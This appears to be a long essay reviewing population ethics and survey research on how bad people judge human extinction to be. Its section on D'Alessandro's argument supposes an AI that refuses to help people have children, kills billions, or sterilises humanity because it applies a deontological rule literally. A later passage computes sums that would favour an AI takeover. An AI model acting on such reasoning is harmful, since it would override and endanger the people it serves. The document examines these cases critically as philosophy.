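The philosopher Melinda Roberts tries to identify someone whom depletion harms. Before the community chooses, any particular future person has only a minute chance of being born under either policy. Depletion worsens his prospects because that life would be at 30 instead of 60. But if his chance of being born is one in a trillion, his expected loss is only 30 trillionths of a unit, which seems far too little to explain what is wrong with the policy. The losses would be large if we added them up over everyone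 who might be born, but a person-affecting view gives no weight to people who never exist.

Others say that we can harm people by causing them to be in a bad condition, even if they would not otherwise have existed. This view fits Depletion well, but it implies that nearly every parent has harmed her children, since every life includes some pain.

The non-identity problem doesn't affect the common-sense objection to an AI system that kills everyone, because its victims already exist and would have been better off without it. The problem matters more for futures in which people survive but live badly for centuries because someone built AI carelessly.

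### No duty to create happy people

Most people think that a couple has no duty to have a child just because the child would be happy, but that it would be wrong to conceive a child who would live in constant agony. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. Frick explains it by comparing having children to making promises. We have strong reason to keep the promises we make and not to make promises we can't keep, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them.

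As Mogensen states the asymmetry, adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. He examines an argument, taken from the philosopher Nils Holtug, that we should therefore let humanity die out. Suppose everyone alive has to decide whether to create a next generation of 8 billion people, 1% of whom would be miserable.

1. If nobody has children, nobody kills or coerces anyone, and we can assume for now that the living lose nothing.
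2. If people do have children, 7.92 billion of them will have lives worth living. By the asymmetry, this is no reason to create them.
3. The other 80 million will have lives not worth living. This is a reason against creating them.
4. Creating the next generation therefore has something against it and nothing in its favour, so it would be better if humanity ended.

Without step 3, the argument would show only that a painless, voluntary extinction is acceptable. But some people in any generation of billions will be miserable, so extinction seems to be required. Scheffler and Handfield would deny that the living lose nothing, since living people's projects need successors. They would still have to weigh that loss against 80 million miserable lives.

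Mogensen thinks the argument fails because it assumes that a bad thing and a neutral thing must add up to something bad. People who accept the asymmetry have reason to reject that assumption, as three possible outcomes show.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Modest | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The asymmetry implies that Modest is no worse than Alone, since Modest only adds two lives worth living. Mixed seems better than Modest, because the same people exist and Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. If Mixed were worse than Alone, Modest would be worse still, which contradicts the asymmetry. So Mixed is not worse than Alone, even though it adds a miserable life. Csaba's happiness doesn't make the world better, but it can cancel out the badness of Beom-seok's misery. The philosopher John Broome calls this neutrality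 "greedy" and considers it a reason to reject the asymmetry.

Broome's opponents can deny that extinction is required if they accept greedy neutrality. But on that view, adding good lives can also cancel out good things. Suppose Afryea would have a welfare of 5 if she lived alone, and 6 if Beom-seok also existed with a welfare of 1. A world where both have 5 would be better than the one where they have 6 and 1, since it has more welfare and shares it equally. Yet by the asymmetry, it is no better than Afryea living alone. So the world where Afryea has 6 isn't better than her living alone either, even though it benefits her and harms nobody. In the same way, new lives might cancel out the value that Frick sees in humanity's survival, or the benefit that Handfield thinks parents get from having successors. Someone who holds the asymmetry may therefore have to say that a voluntary end to humanity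 would be no worse than thousands of years of good lives. Finneron-Burns already accepts something close to this, but many people won't.

The philosopher David Benatar goes further and argues that coming into existence is always a net harm. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. If a life would contain a long period of bliss and then some mild suffering, Benatar would say that the suffering counts against starting it and the bliss does not count in its favour, so it would be better never to have been born. Mogensen finds the same flaw in this argument, because the bliss could cancel out the suffering without being an advantage over never existing.

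### Why strict limits on harm might forbid almost everything

Many people think that killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and that the reasons against causing a harm are stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) argues that anyone who holds both views should do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen consider a drive to the supermarket for milk. You delay other people very slightly, and a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises an egg. If you alter the timing of one other person's whole life, you will on average have altered one conception. The new child will grow up and alter other conceptions. MacAskill and Mogensen report that an American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and that three in every thousand accidents are fatal. So about one in a hundred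 of the drivers who exist because of your trip will be in a fatal crash. Over the centuries, your trip may cause thousands of deaths. It will probably also prevent about as many, because drivers who would otherwise have existed will never be born.

Suppose it causes a thousand deaths and prevents a thousand, and that causing a death counts ten times as much as preventing one. The balance is then

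1,000 × 1 − 1,000 × 10 = −9,000

and no carton of milk can make up for that. If you stay at home, people will still die in crashes, but you will only have allowed their deaths.

MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of magic dice to show that this isn't just an artifact of the arithmetic. Rolling the dice gets you a dollar and, depending on the number, either saves a life or kills someone. Most people would think it wrong to roll them. Driving to the supermarket has the same structure, except that far more lives are at stake.

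MacAskill and Mogensen find the conclusion absurd and infer that something in common-sense morality has to change. Lenman has argued that we can normally ignore effects that nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that we can't ignore every effect below some fixed probability. Someone willing to press a button despite a tiny chance that it would kill one person should reconsider on learning that it might kill a million.

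A better objection is that the drive doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, since any given stranger is as likely to benefit from it as to suffer. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, argues that when an act doesn't increase anybody's risk of harm, causing harm is no worse than allowing it. On this view, driving to buy milk would again be permissible.

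MacAskill and Mogensen had already described a case that raises a problem for this sort of answer. A town considers buying an ambulance with an AI system that will run over a pedestrian if that is the only way to get several patients to hospital. Everyone in the town would have a better chance of survival with the ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would be wrong. Unruh's principle seems to permit it. This implication is much easier to accept than having to sit still until one starves, and some people will think the town should buy the ambulance anyway. The principle also would not permit a company to launch a dangerous AI system, since that would raise the risk of an early death for at least the young and healthy.

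MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. If the distant effects of our actions matter most, we may act when we are trying to improve the distant future, for example by making extinction less likely. But then everything we do, even a trip to the supermarket, would have to serve that aim. People who accept this can keep their limits on harming others, but they can no longer say that someone who gives a tenth of her income to charity has done enough, or object that utilitarianism asks too much.

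### An AI that followed the rules

Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even if they would have the best results. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that building several well-known versions into an AI system would not make it safe. Such theories might seem suitable for AI because most of them restrict harming people, whereas a strict utilitarian system would harm people whenever the benefits were large enough.

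According to one common-sense principle, it is wrong to cause harm unless the benefits are dramatically greater. But anyone who has a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure. If the benefits must be ten times the harm, a life with 50 units of good and 10 of bad fails the test, although most people would be glad to have it. The principle therefore implies that it is wrong to have children, even if almost everybody's life is worth living.

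An AI system that accepted this might simply refuse to help people have children. Deontologists usually think, for example, that a rule against killing forbids each of us to kill but doesn't require us to minimise killings in the world. However, the system might expect people to use it, or later versions of it, to settle space and create 10²³ people or more. A few philosophers think we should violate some rights now if this is the only way to avoid violating many more ourselves later. A system that agreed might kill ten billion people to avoid helping to create the far larger number who would live later. One with a firmer rule against killing might instead sterilise everyone, or persuade political leaders that humanity should stop reproducing.

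D'Alessandro finds similar problems in other moral views. An AI system that followed the contractualist test of reasonable rejection could decide that humans who object to extinction are unreasonable. Other philosophers deny that the deaths of many are worse than the death of one, and some of them would decide whom to save by a lottery weighted by the number of people in each group. In a choice between extinction and losing half the population, the lottery would give a one in three chance of extinction.

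Adding an absolute ban on killing doesn't easily solve this. Almost any act has some chance of leading to a death, so a ban on all such acts would forbid almost everything. A ban on acts above a certain level of risk wouldn't help a system choose between two forbidden acts, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone.

This is a good argument against giving a powerful system one of these formulas and expecting it to apply it literally. It is weaker against common-sense morality as a whole, which condemns forcibly sterilising humanity at least as firmly as it condemns any harm that parents do to their children. D'Alessandro accepts that most people would give up a moral theory if they discovered it recommended such a thing, but doubts that we can rely on an AI system to do the same. A system that learned from ordinary human judgments might do so, but nobody should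 risk everyone's life on that possibility. He thinks designers should generally put human survival first when it conflicts with moral principles, partly because people can usually undo a safety measure, unlike extinction.

### Two thousand birds and two hundred thousand

Common-sense judgments about extinction also depend on feelings that don't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds, a second group 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

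This tendency is called scope neglect. A common explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and offer an amount based on how that makes them feel. Critics of the study point out that it described even 200,000 birds as only about 2% of the population, so people might reasonably have thought that all three numbers were small. Each person also saw just one of the numbers, which made it hard to judge whether it was large.

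But if people's concern barely changes between 2,000 and 200,000, it is unlikely to change much between 80 million deaths and 8 billion. Someone who feels that Parfit's two wars are about equally dreadful may have reached the limit of what she can feel, so her reaction is weak evidence about how the two compare.

Scope neglect doesn't show that we should add up welfare as total utilitarians do. Someone who wants a species of bird to survive, but doesn't much care how many birds there are, could sensibly offer the same sum however many birds it would save. But few of us would defend paying the same to save ten times as many people. We can use arithmetic to correct our feelings about the deaths of people alive today without accepting that possible future people count too.

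### What every theory gives up

Common-sense morality and utilitarianism both have unwelcome implications, which raises the question of whether a better theory could avoid them all. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems suggesting that it couldn't. One of them concerns five conditions on when one population is better than another:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.
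- Raising enough badly off people almost to the level of one well-off person can make up for a slight loss to that person.
- Raising enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives can make up for a slight loss to one other person.
- Some group of miserable lives is so bad that adding it would be no better than adding any number of lives worth living.
- Adding some group of excellent lives would be at least as good as adding some group of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

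Each of these five conditions is hard to deny, but Arrhenius showed that no consistent ranking of populations satisfies them all. Total utilitarianism violates the last one, because enough lives barely worth living outweigh any terrible lives that come with them. This is a worse version of the repugnant conclusion. Theories with a positive threshold violate the fourth, because they can rank a world of torment above one of mildly pleasant lives. Someone who holds common-sense morality can avoid the problem by refusing to rank populations at all, but then they can't say whether the world would be worse without us.

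So every theory that ranks populations has to accept something implausible, and pointing this out about one theory can't refute it unless its rivals do better. The theories still aren't all equally good, since one that denied the first condition would be far less believable than one that denied the last.

### Acting without knowing which theory is right

People who can't decide between moral theories still have to act. One method is to multiply the value that each theory assigns to an option by one's confidence in the theory, and add up the results. Suppose you have 20% confidence in total utilitarianism and 80% in a view on which a painless, voluntary extinction would be slightly better than survival, by the equivalent of a million lives. If 10¹⁶ good lives are to come, the value of survival is

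0.2 × 10¹⁶ − 0.8 × 10⁶

which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ lives. Survival would win even if your confidence in total utilitarianism were one in a billion.

This result depends on measuring both theories in the same units, and there is no agreed way to do that. Mogensen describes a proposal by MacAskill and colleagues to rescale theories that have no common unit, so that theories in which you have equal confidence carry equal weight. In a choice between two options, the difference in value between them is then no larger on one theory than on another. With the same 80% and 20% confidence, extinction would be the preferred option.

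Mogensen also thinks that this kind of weighting tends to make people more pessimistic about the future. For example, some theories say a life adds value only if its welfare is above a positive threshold, but hardly any set the threshold below zero. If you are equally confident in total utilitarianism, which sets the threshold at zero, and in a theory that sets it at 10, you should act roughly as if it were 5, and a future full of lives with welfare of 4 would count as a loss. Average utilitarianism might have the opposite effect, but it is unclear how to compare its units with those of the other theories.

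In the moral parliament that Bostrom mentioned, by contrast, the theories' delegates can bargain before they vote. If you had 20% confidence in total utilitarianism, its delegates would have 20 of the 100 seats and would lose a simple vote on voluntary extinction. But they care about extinction far more than the other delegates do, so they could offer to support those delegates on another issue, such as health care for people alive now, in return for letting humanity continue. A donor who followed this method might spend about a fifth of her money on reducing extinction risk, whereas weighting the theories in common units could lead her to spend all of it that way.

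The methods can also disagree about AI successors. Suppose total utilitarianism implies that killing everyone and letting AIs take over would add 1% to the value of those 10¹⁶ lives, or 10¹⁴ lives' worth. Multiplied by 20%, this comes to 2 × 10¹³. Even if, on the common-sense view, each of the eight billion killings were a thousand times as bad as the loss of one possible life, multiplying the total by 80% would give only 6.4 × 10¹², so the sum would favor the takeover. In the parliament, the utilitarians would have only 20 votes for it, and it is hard to imagine what they could offer the other 80 delegates in exchange for allowing everyone to be killed.

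## Experiments on how bad people think human extinction is

To represent common-sense morality in a moral parliament, we need to know what most people think, and philosophers have usually guessed. Parfit guessed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. Barnett guessed that most people would choose a century of utopia over the survival of the species. Psychologists have begun to test such guesses by describing catastrophes and imaginary populations to members of the public and asking which are worse.

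In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. On scales from 1 to 7, the average answer was 6.0 for how strongly people felt that extinction needs to be prevented, and 5.7 for whether we have a moral obligation to prevent it.

The same people expected the future to be about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse, as a total utilitarian would predict. The correlation was 0.51, so differences in one answer account for about a quarter of the differences in the other. People who thought that a new happy person makes the world better were also more likely to call extinction bad, but this correlation was weak (0.22). Neither result shows why people answered as they did. Optimists judged extinction worse than pessimists did, so a cheerful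 temperament might explain some of the pattern without any reasoning about future welfare.

### Parfit's question, asked five ways

People can think extinction is very bad without thinking it's much worse than a catastrophe that nearly causes it. To find out how people compare the two, Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 British participants a version of Parfit's question. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" and didn't mention nuclear war. They also had the smaller catastrophe kill 80% of people instead of 99%, so that recovery would seem more plausible.

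Participants first ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, 80% of people dying, and everyone dying. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Anyone who chose the second counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Each participant saw one of five versions. The control version described only the three outcomes. In the second, the catastrophes killed zebras instead of people, and in the third, they made people sterile without killing them. The fourth was the control version plus a request to remember the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could go on to a long future unless it went extinct. The last described this future as better than today "in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime or depression.

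Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also repeated two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table covers only participants who ranked the outcomes as expected, and gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
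|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's guess was right for the control version, where most people in all three ordinary samples thought the first difference was greater. But in the utopia version, most people agreed with Parfit that the second difference was greater.

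The zebra version was meant to reduce sympathy for the victims. If people in the control version are thinking mainly about individual deaths, they should think less about those deaths and more about the species when the victims are animals. The results fit this explanation. But many people already think of wild animals as species to conserve and of humans as individuals with rights, so they may have applied a different standard to zebras. Still, the result shows that many people can value a species' survival separately from the lives of its members, much as Frick thinks we should value humanity's survival.

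Sterilisation kills no one, but it would still harm the many people who want children and would be unable to have them. In a world of 8 billion, the first step would make 6.4 billion people sterile and the second another 1.6 billion. Someone who cared only about this harm would still find the first step worse. A version in which everyone freely chose not to have children would avoid this problem.

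The sterilisation result was also less certain than the others. In the American sample, the share rose only from 19% to 29%, which narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059, when the usual standard is below 0.05). In the British and American samples combined, it rose from 22% to 39%, so the effect is probably real but may be smaller in the United States.

Schubert and colleagues conclude from the fourth version that people neglect the long-term consequences unless someone reminds them. Another explanation is that people learned from the reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people. The control version leaves out whether recovery is possible. A participant who thought it wasn't would see the whole future as lost in the first step, leaving little more to lose in the second. The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers hoped for.

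The utopia version changed even more. Besides making the future wonderful, it made recovery certain and added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some people may have responded to the loss of culture rather than the happiness of future generations. No version described a long and miserable future. Many people should have preferred extinction to such a future if their answers depended on future welfare in the way that total utilitarianism requires.

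### How much worse extinction has to seem

To count as finding extinction uniquely bad, a participant had to care a great deal about humanity's future. The 23% in the control version therefore leaves out people who care about it less.

Suppose that *N* people are alive, that the smaller catastrophe kills a share *s* of them, and that someone thinks the end of humanity is as bad as *L* further deaths. For her, the first step is as bad as *sN* deaths, and the second is as bad as (1 − *s*)*N* + *L*. The second is worse only if

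*L* > (2*s* − 1)*N*

With 8 billion people, this gives the following thresholds.

| Share killed by the smaller catastrophe | *L* must be greater than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 1.6 billion deaths |
| 80% (Schubert and colleagues) | 4.8 billion deaths |
| 99% (Parfit) | 7.84 billion deaths |

Someone who thought the end of humanity was as bad as another 4 billion deaths would still say the first step was worse. But if people in the utopia version were adding up deaths in this way, most gave the lost future more weight than the deaths of over half the world's population.

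People probably don't add up deaths so exactly. If their feelings level off at large numbers, as they did with the drowning birds, losing 80% of humanity may feel almost as bad as losing everyone, and the second step, to extinction, will seem small. Researchers could learn more by varying the share killed in the smaller catastrophe. If it were exactly half, both steps would involve the same number of deaths, and even a slight extra concern for humanity's survival should make people judge the second step worse. The share at which people's answers switched would then give a rough measure of *L*.

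The percentages also leave out everyone who didn't rank the outcomes as expected. Some of these participants may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to live on in the ruins. Among the British, counting them lowers the control figure from 23% to 19% and the figure for long-term consequences from 50% to 39%, so the reminder still has a large effect. Counting them matters more for the Oxford students, because a third of those who saw the control version gave another ranking. Of all the students who saw that version, 24% found extinction uniquely bad, not much above the 19% among the British.

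In both public samples, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The test measures whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's view, but people who do well on the test may differ from others in many other ways.

Of the people who put existential risk first, 24 of the 28 who answered the second question in the control version found extinction uniquely bad, even without the promise of utopia. Schubert and colleagues think this judgment may be an important reason why people devote themselves to preventing extinction. Devotion to the cause could also lead people to the judgment, since the researchers recruited this group through the *Effective Altruism Newsletter* and social media groups about existential risk, where people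 are likely to have met Parfit's question and his answer to it.

### Whether people want more happy people

The total utilitarian case requires that adding good lives makes the world better. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments, with Americans recruited online, that tested whether people agree.

In one experiment, participants imagined adding one extremely happy or extremely unhappy person to a world. They rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference. Adding a happy person scored 5.6 if the world was empty and 4.7 if it already contained 10 billion people who were neither happy nor unhappy. Adding an unhappy person scored 2.4 in the empty world and 3.1 in the populated one. So participants thought adding the happy person was about as good as adding the unhappy one was bad.

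This casts doubt on some philosophers' claim that the procreation asymmetry is common sense. Caviola and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Dean Spears, in which participants read about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Only 15% thought the child's suffering would be relevant to the decision but its happiness would not. Nearly 75% thought both were relevant. None of this shows that people believe in a *duty* to have happy children, since someone can think a world would be better without thinking anyone has to bring it about.

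People may also have been thinking about average happiness. Adding one blissful person greatly raises the average in a world where everyone else is neutral, and in an empty world her happiness is the average. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was only 4.5 out of 7.

Caviola and colleagues next asked people which of two civilisations they would prefer to come into existence. Both would last for millions of years, but one would always have ten times as many people as the other. Everyone in both would be equally happy, with several Earth-like planets available and no overpopulation or shortage of resources. Other participants made the same choice about civilisations of unhappy people, and both groups later considered people whose lives were neutral. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strong preference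 for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

| Number of people alive at a time | Happy lives | Neutral lives | Unhappy lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred a civilisation of ten thousand happy people to one of one thousand, but they preferred one billion to ten billion. For a total utilitarian, the larger civilisation is ten times as good in every comparison, and the choice between one billion and ten billion matters most because the difference is nine billion happy people. Participants' median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million according to the paper's results section and 1 million according to its discussion. Many cities today have more people than either figure.

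The middle column suggests that much of this has nothing to do with happiness, since people also became less keen on larger populations when the lives were neutral. Several participants mentioned overcrowding in their comments, although they had been told there would be none. At every size, happy civilisations scored slightly higher than neutral ones, so happiness may have counted in favour of a larger population even among billions, but not enough to outweigh a dislike of such large numbers. The instructions also didn't rule out other humans elsewhere, so someone who chose the smaller civilisation wasn't necessarily choosing fewer humans overall.

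### Averages, totals and contradictions

Most participants cared about both average and total happiness. Caviola and colleagues asked them to compare 1,000 people at the maximum happiness of 100 with much larger populations of less happy people. They tended to prefer 100,000 people at 90, were roughly indifferent about 100,000 at 70, and preferred the 1,000 to 100,000 at 50. They even preferred the 1,000 to a billion people at 50, although the billion would have 500,000 times the total happiness.

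A happiness of 50 was supposed to mean a life well above neutral, so these participants rejected something much milder than Parfit's repugnant conclusion. But Caviola and colleagues excluded 159 of the 622 people they recruited for this experiment for not understanding that 0 meant feeling neither good nor bad. Some of the rest may still have read 50 out of 100 as a poor mark.

In the last experiment, thinking about averages led people to a much stranger answer. Participants compared 1,000 people in the worst misery imaginable, at −100, with a population containing the same 1,000 and another 1,000 at −90. They tended to prefer the second, although it only added a thousand people in terrible suffering. Yet when Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms about new unhappy people whose lives were less bad than the average, participants said it would be bad for those people to exist. About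 a third of those asked about unhappy populations contradicted themselves in this way.

Asking people to think carefully before answering made them care somewhat more about totals, but they still slightly favoured the thousand people at 100 over the billion at 50. In the last experiment, 7% to 16% of participants gave the most extreme answer in favour of totals, depending on the comparison, and 17% to 40% gave the most extreme answer in favour of averages.

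People also disagree with total utilitarians about how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Caviola and colleagues described a world in which some people constantly feel as if they are falling in love and the rest as if they are being tortured. On average, participants thought that about 75% of people would have to be happy for it to be better for the world to exist than not. Torture may be more intense than love, so a further experiment used mild feelings and stated that the good and bad ones were equally strong. The average answer was still 62%, though the most common was 51%. A total utilitarian would therefore think a future in which 55% of lives were happy and 45% equally unhappy was worth having, but the average participant would not.

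### A long, small humanity or a short, large one

Wanting humanity to survive is different from wanting there to be many people. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking people to choose between a humanity with 1 million people alive at a time for 300,000 years and one with 1 billion alive at a time for 300 years. Both contain 3 billion lives of a hundred years and the same total happiness.

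Total and average utilitarians should both be indifferent between two futures with the same total and average welfare. Coleman and colleagues found that people preferred the future in which humanity was smaller but lasted longer. They infer that people value humanity's continued existence for reasons beyond the welfare of the people in it. If so, most people disagree with Handfield, who saw no reason to prefer a long-lived species with the population of Swindon to a short-lived one with the population of New York.

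The result comes from a conference poster, and no full paper on the experiment seems to have appeared. The poster's abstract omits the number of participants and the size of the preference, so the result is weaker evidence than the other experiments here.

Participants might instead have chosen the longer future because they preferred its population size. Caviola and colleagues found that people liked civilisations of about a million and disliked ones in the billions. An experiment could test this by offering a choice between 1,000 people at a time for 300 million years and 1 million at a time for 300,000 years, each again totalling 300 billion years of life. People who want humanity to last should choose the first future, and people who prefer populations of about a million should choose the second.

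Participants may also have doubted that happiness would really be the same. In Handfield's model, every generation except the last benefits from having successors. If generations last a hundred years, one in three people in the short humanity belongs to its last generation, compared with one in 3,000 in the long humanity. With the earlier figures of 60 for a generation's own goods and 20 for having successors, the average life is worth about 73 in the short humanity and almost 80 in the long one. A utilitarian who believed this would choose the long humanity too. Coleman and colleagues planned a second study on the related idea that people find their own lives more meaningful when they know humanity will continue for a long time.

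### Separating the parts of Barnett's choice

Barnett posed a hypothetical choice between a century of utopia followed by aliens and two years of misery followed by new humans. He used it to argue that people do not mainly care about the survival of the species. Nobody seems to have surveyed the public on this choice, but most people would very likely choose the century of utopia.

That answer would reveal little about how they value human survival, because Barnett changes several things at once. In the first future, the one with the aliens, everyone gets 98 more years, is far happier during them and avoids a painful death. The second future's only advantage is that the replacements are human, and Barnett weakens even this by stipulating that they are a completely distinct set of people. They aren't anyone's grandchildren and may know nothing of our music or science, so people who want their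 families and projects to continue have little reason to prefer them.

A fairer question would keep everything the same for people alive today. Suppose everyone lives another fifty good years and dies painlessly, without knowing what will happen afterwards. The Earth then passes to one of the successors below, or to nobody. All the successors would be equally numerous and equally happy. The table shows which futures four kinds of people should welcome if each cared only about the thing named at the top of their column.

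| Who comes next | Total welfare | The welfare of people alive today | The human species | Our own culture and projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our descendants | Yes | Indifferent | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated humans | Yes | Indifferent | Yes | No |
| AIs that continue our culture | Yes | Indifferent | No | Yes |
| Aliens | Yes | Indifferent | No | No |
| Nobody | No | Indifferent | No | No |

Participants could then say how many of the fifty years they would want everyone to give up to have one successor instead of another. Someone who would give up ten years to have human descendants instead of aliens, but none to have unrelated humans instead of aliens, cares about descent or culture more than about the species. The answers would also show how strong these preferences are, which a simple choice between successors can't do.

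The experiment should also vary how the change comes about. *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, asks whether it would matter if our extinction were completely voluntary, or if a new species of humans replaced us. Philosophers' answers are no better a guide to public opinion than those of effective altruists, because philosophers have spent years thinking about such arguments. The experiment could present members of the public with one version in which people gradually stop having children and another in which their successors kill them. If people accepted happy AI successors in the first version but rejected them in the second, they would be objecting to the killing.

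### What people think of AI successors

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked members of the public whether they would accept AI successors with good lives. The debate between Barnett and his critics therefore lacks important evidence, since they disagree about how much ordinary people care whether their successors are human.

Related research suggests that the wording of such an experiment would matter. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) compared people's reactions to sentient AIs and to autonomous AIs, which can act independently. Sentience changed people's reactions more on average. It also made AIs seem more autonomous, and did so more strongly than autonomy made them seem sentient. Describing AI successors as able to feel happiness might therefore also make them seem more independent of humans. If participants then rejected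 these successors, it would be unclear whether they doubted the value of an AI's happiness or feared losing control.

Many participants might also refuse to believe that an AI could feel anything. Caviola and colleagues faced a similar problem, so they asked people whether they accepted the assumptions of each scenario and excluded those who didn't. An experiment on AI successors would do better to keep both groups and report them separately, because a person who rejects AI successors on the grounds that they would feel nothing may disagree with Barnett only about whether AIs can feel, and not about what matters morally.

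## Surveys on how much people would give up to prevent extinction

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but they also think poverty and poor hospitals are bad, and a government can't prioritize everything. To find out what people want it to prioritize, researchers have to ask them how much of one good they would give up for another, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

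Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, report five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. In July 2022, they asked 185 Americans how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next 100 years, and how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answers were 5% and 30%. The table also gives other answers from the same people, and a ranking by 251 Americans in March 2024.

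| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Would extinction in the next 100 years be good, bad or neither? | 69% said bad, 6.5% good |
| Should reducing the risk be the very highest priority? | 63% agreed |
| What share of the world's income should go to reducing it? | 11% (they thought it was now 2%) |
| How likely would extinction have to be to come first? | 30% (they thought it was 5%) |
| Where does it rank among eight issues? | Sixth |

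These answers don't fit together well. Although 63% agreed that preventing extinction should be the very highest priority, 71% said extinction would have to be more likely than they thought it was to deserve that priority. At least 34% of the sample must have given both answers. People give up nothing by agreeing with a statement, and they may agree just as readily that schools or hospitals should come first.

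The spending question has a similar weakness. The world's income is more than $100 trillion a year, so 11% is over $11 trillion a year, more than 25 times the cost of Shulman and Thornley's ten-year package. Someone earning $50,000 a year might hesitate if she had to pay her share of $5,500 a year.

People ranked healthcare first, followed by poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Extinction came sixth of the eight issues, ahead of transport and car crashes, with an average rank of 5.3. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.7, higher than the 2.3 it would have been if every rank had been equally common. Many people must therefore have put extinction near the top and many near the bottom.

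Even someone who goes by the number of deaths could reasonably rank healthcare above preventing extinction. A 5% chance that eight billion people die within a century amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or 4 million a year. If better healthcare could prevent a tenth of the 62 million deaths that happen each year, it would save more people than eliminating the risk of extinction, unless one also counts future generations or the years of life each person loses.

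Asking how likely extinction would have to be also ignores how much people could reduce the risk. Spending a billion dollars to remove a 1% risk would be an excellent use of money, but spending it on a 30% risk that nobody can reduce would be a poor one. Of the Americans in the 2022 survey, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but Coleman and colleagues didn't ask by how much.

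In February 2023, 143 people in China gave a median estimate of 15% and a median requirement of 40%. Neither figure was significantly different, statistically, from the American sample's. Coleman and colleagues had expected lower estimates in China, partly because people in collectivist societies tend to be more optimistic about the future. Unlike the Americans, the Chinese participants estimated the risk for "this century" instead of the next 100 years. They also came from a different online panel, where 59 of the 202 people recruited failed an attention check.

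### Attempts to change people's priorities

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities by making the scale of extinction more vivid. In January 2023, they split 1,000 Americans into two groups. One group first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people and said how likely it would have to be to become society's highest priority. Both groups then answered the same question about a risk to the whole world. Those who had thought about the city gave a median of 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other group.

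Even 9.5% is far too high if only the number of deaths matters. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so a one-in-8,000 chance of extinction carries the same expected number of deaths as the certain destruction of the city.

Participants also rated extinction against five other issues on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the other issue) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction). The average was 0.64 for those who had thought about the city and 0.54 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who had thought about the city set a lower threshold for extinction, but did not give it noticeably more priority.

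In March 2023, Coleman and colleagues surveyed a new group of 568 Americans and taught some of them about expected value. The lesson took 10 to 15 minutes and used examples such as a volcano that probably won't erupt but could kill thousands. Of the people who took the lesson, 85% solved at least two of the three practice problems. But as a group they gave extinction almost the same priority as people who hadn't taken it (−0.69 and −0.68). Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was also lower, at 5% instead of 12%, perhaps because the lesson made them more careful with probabilities.

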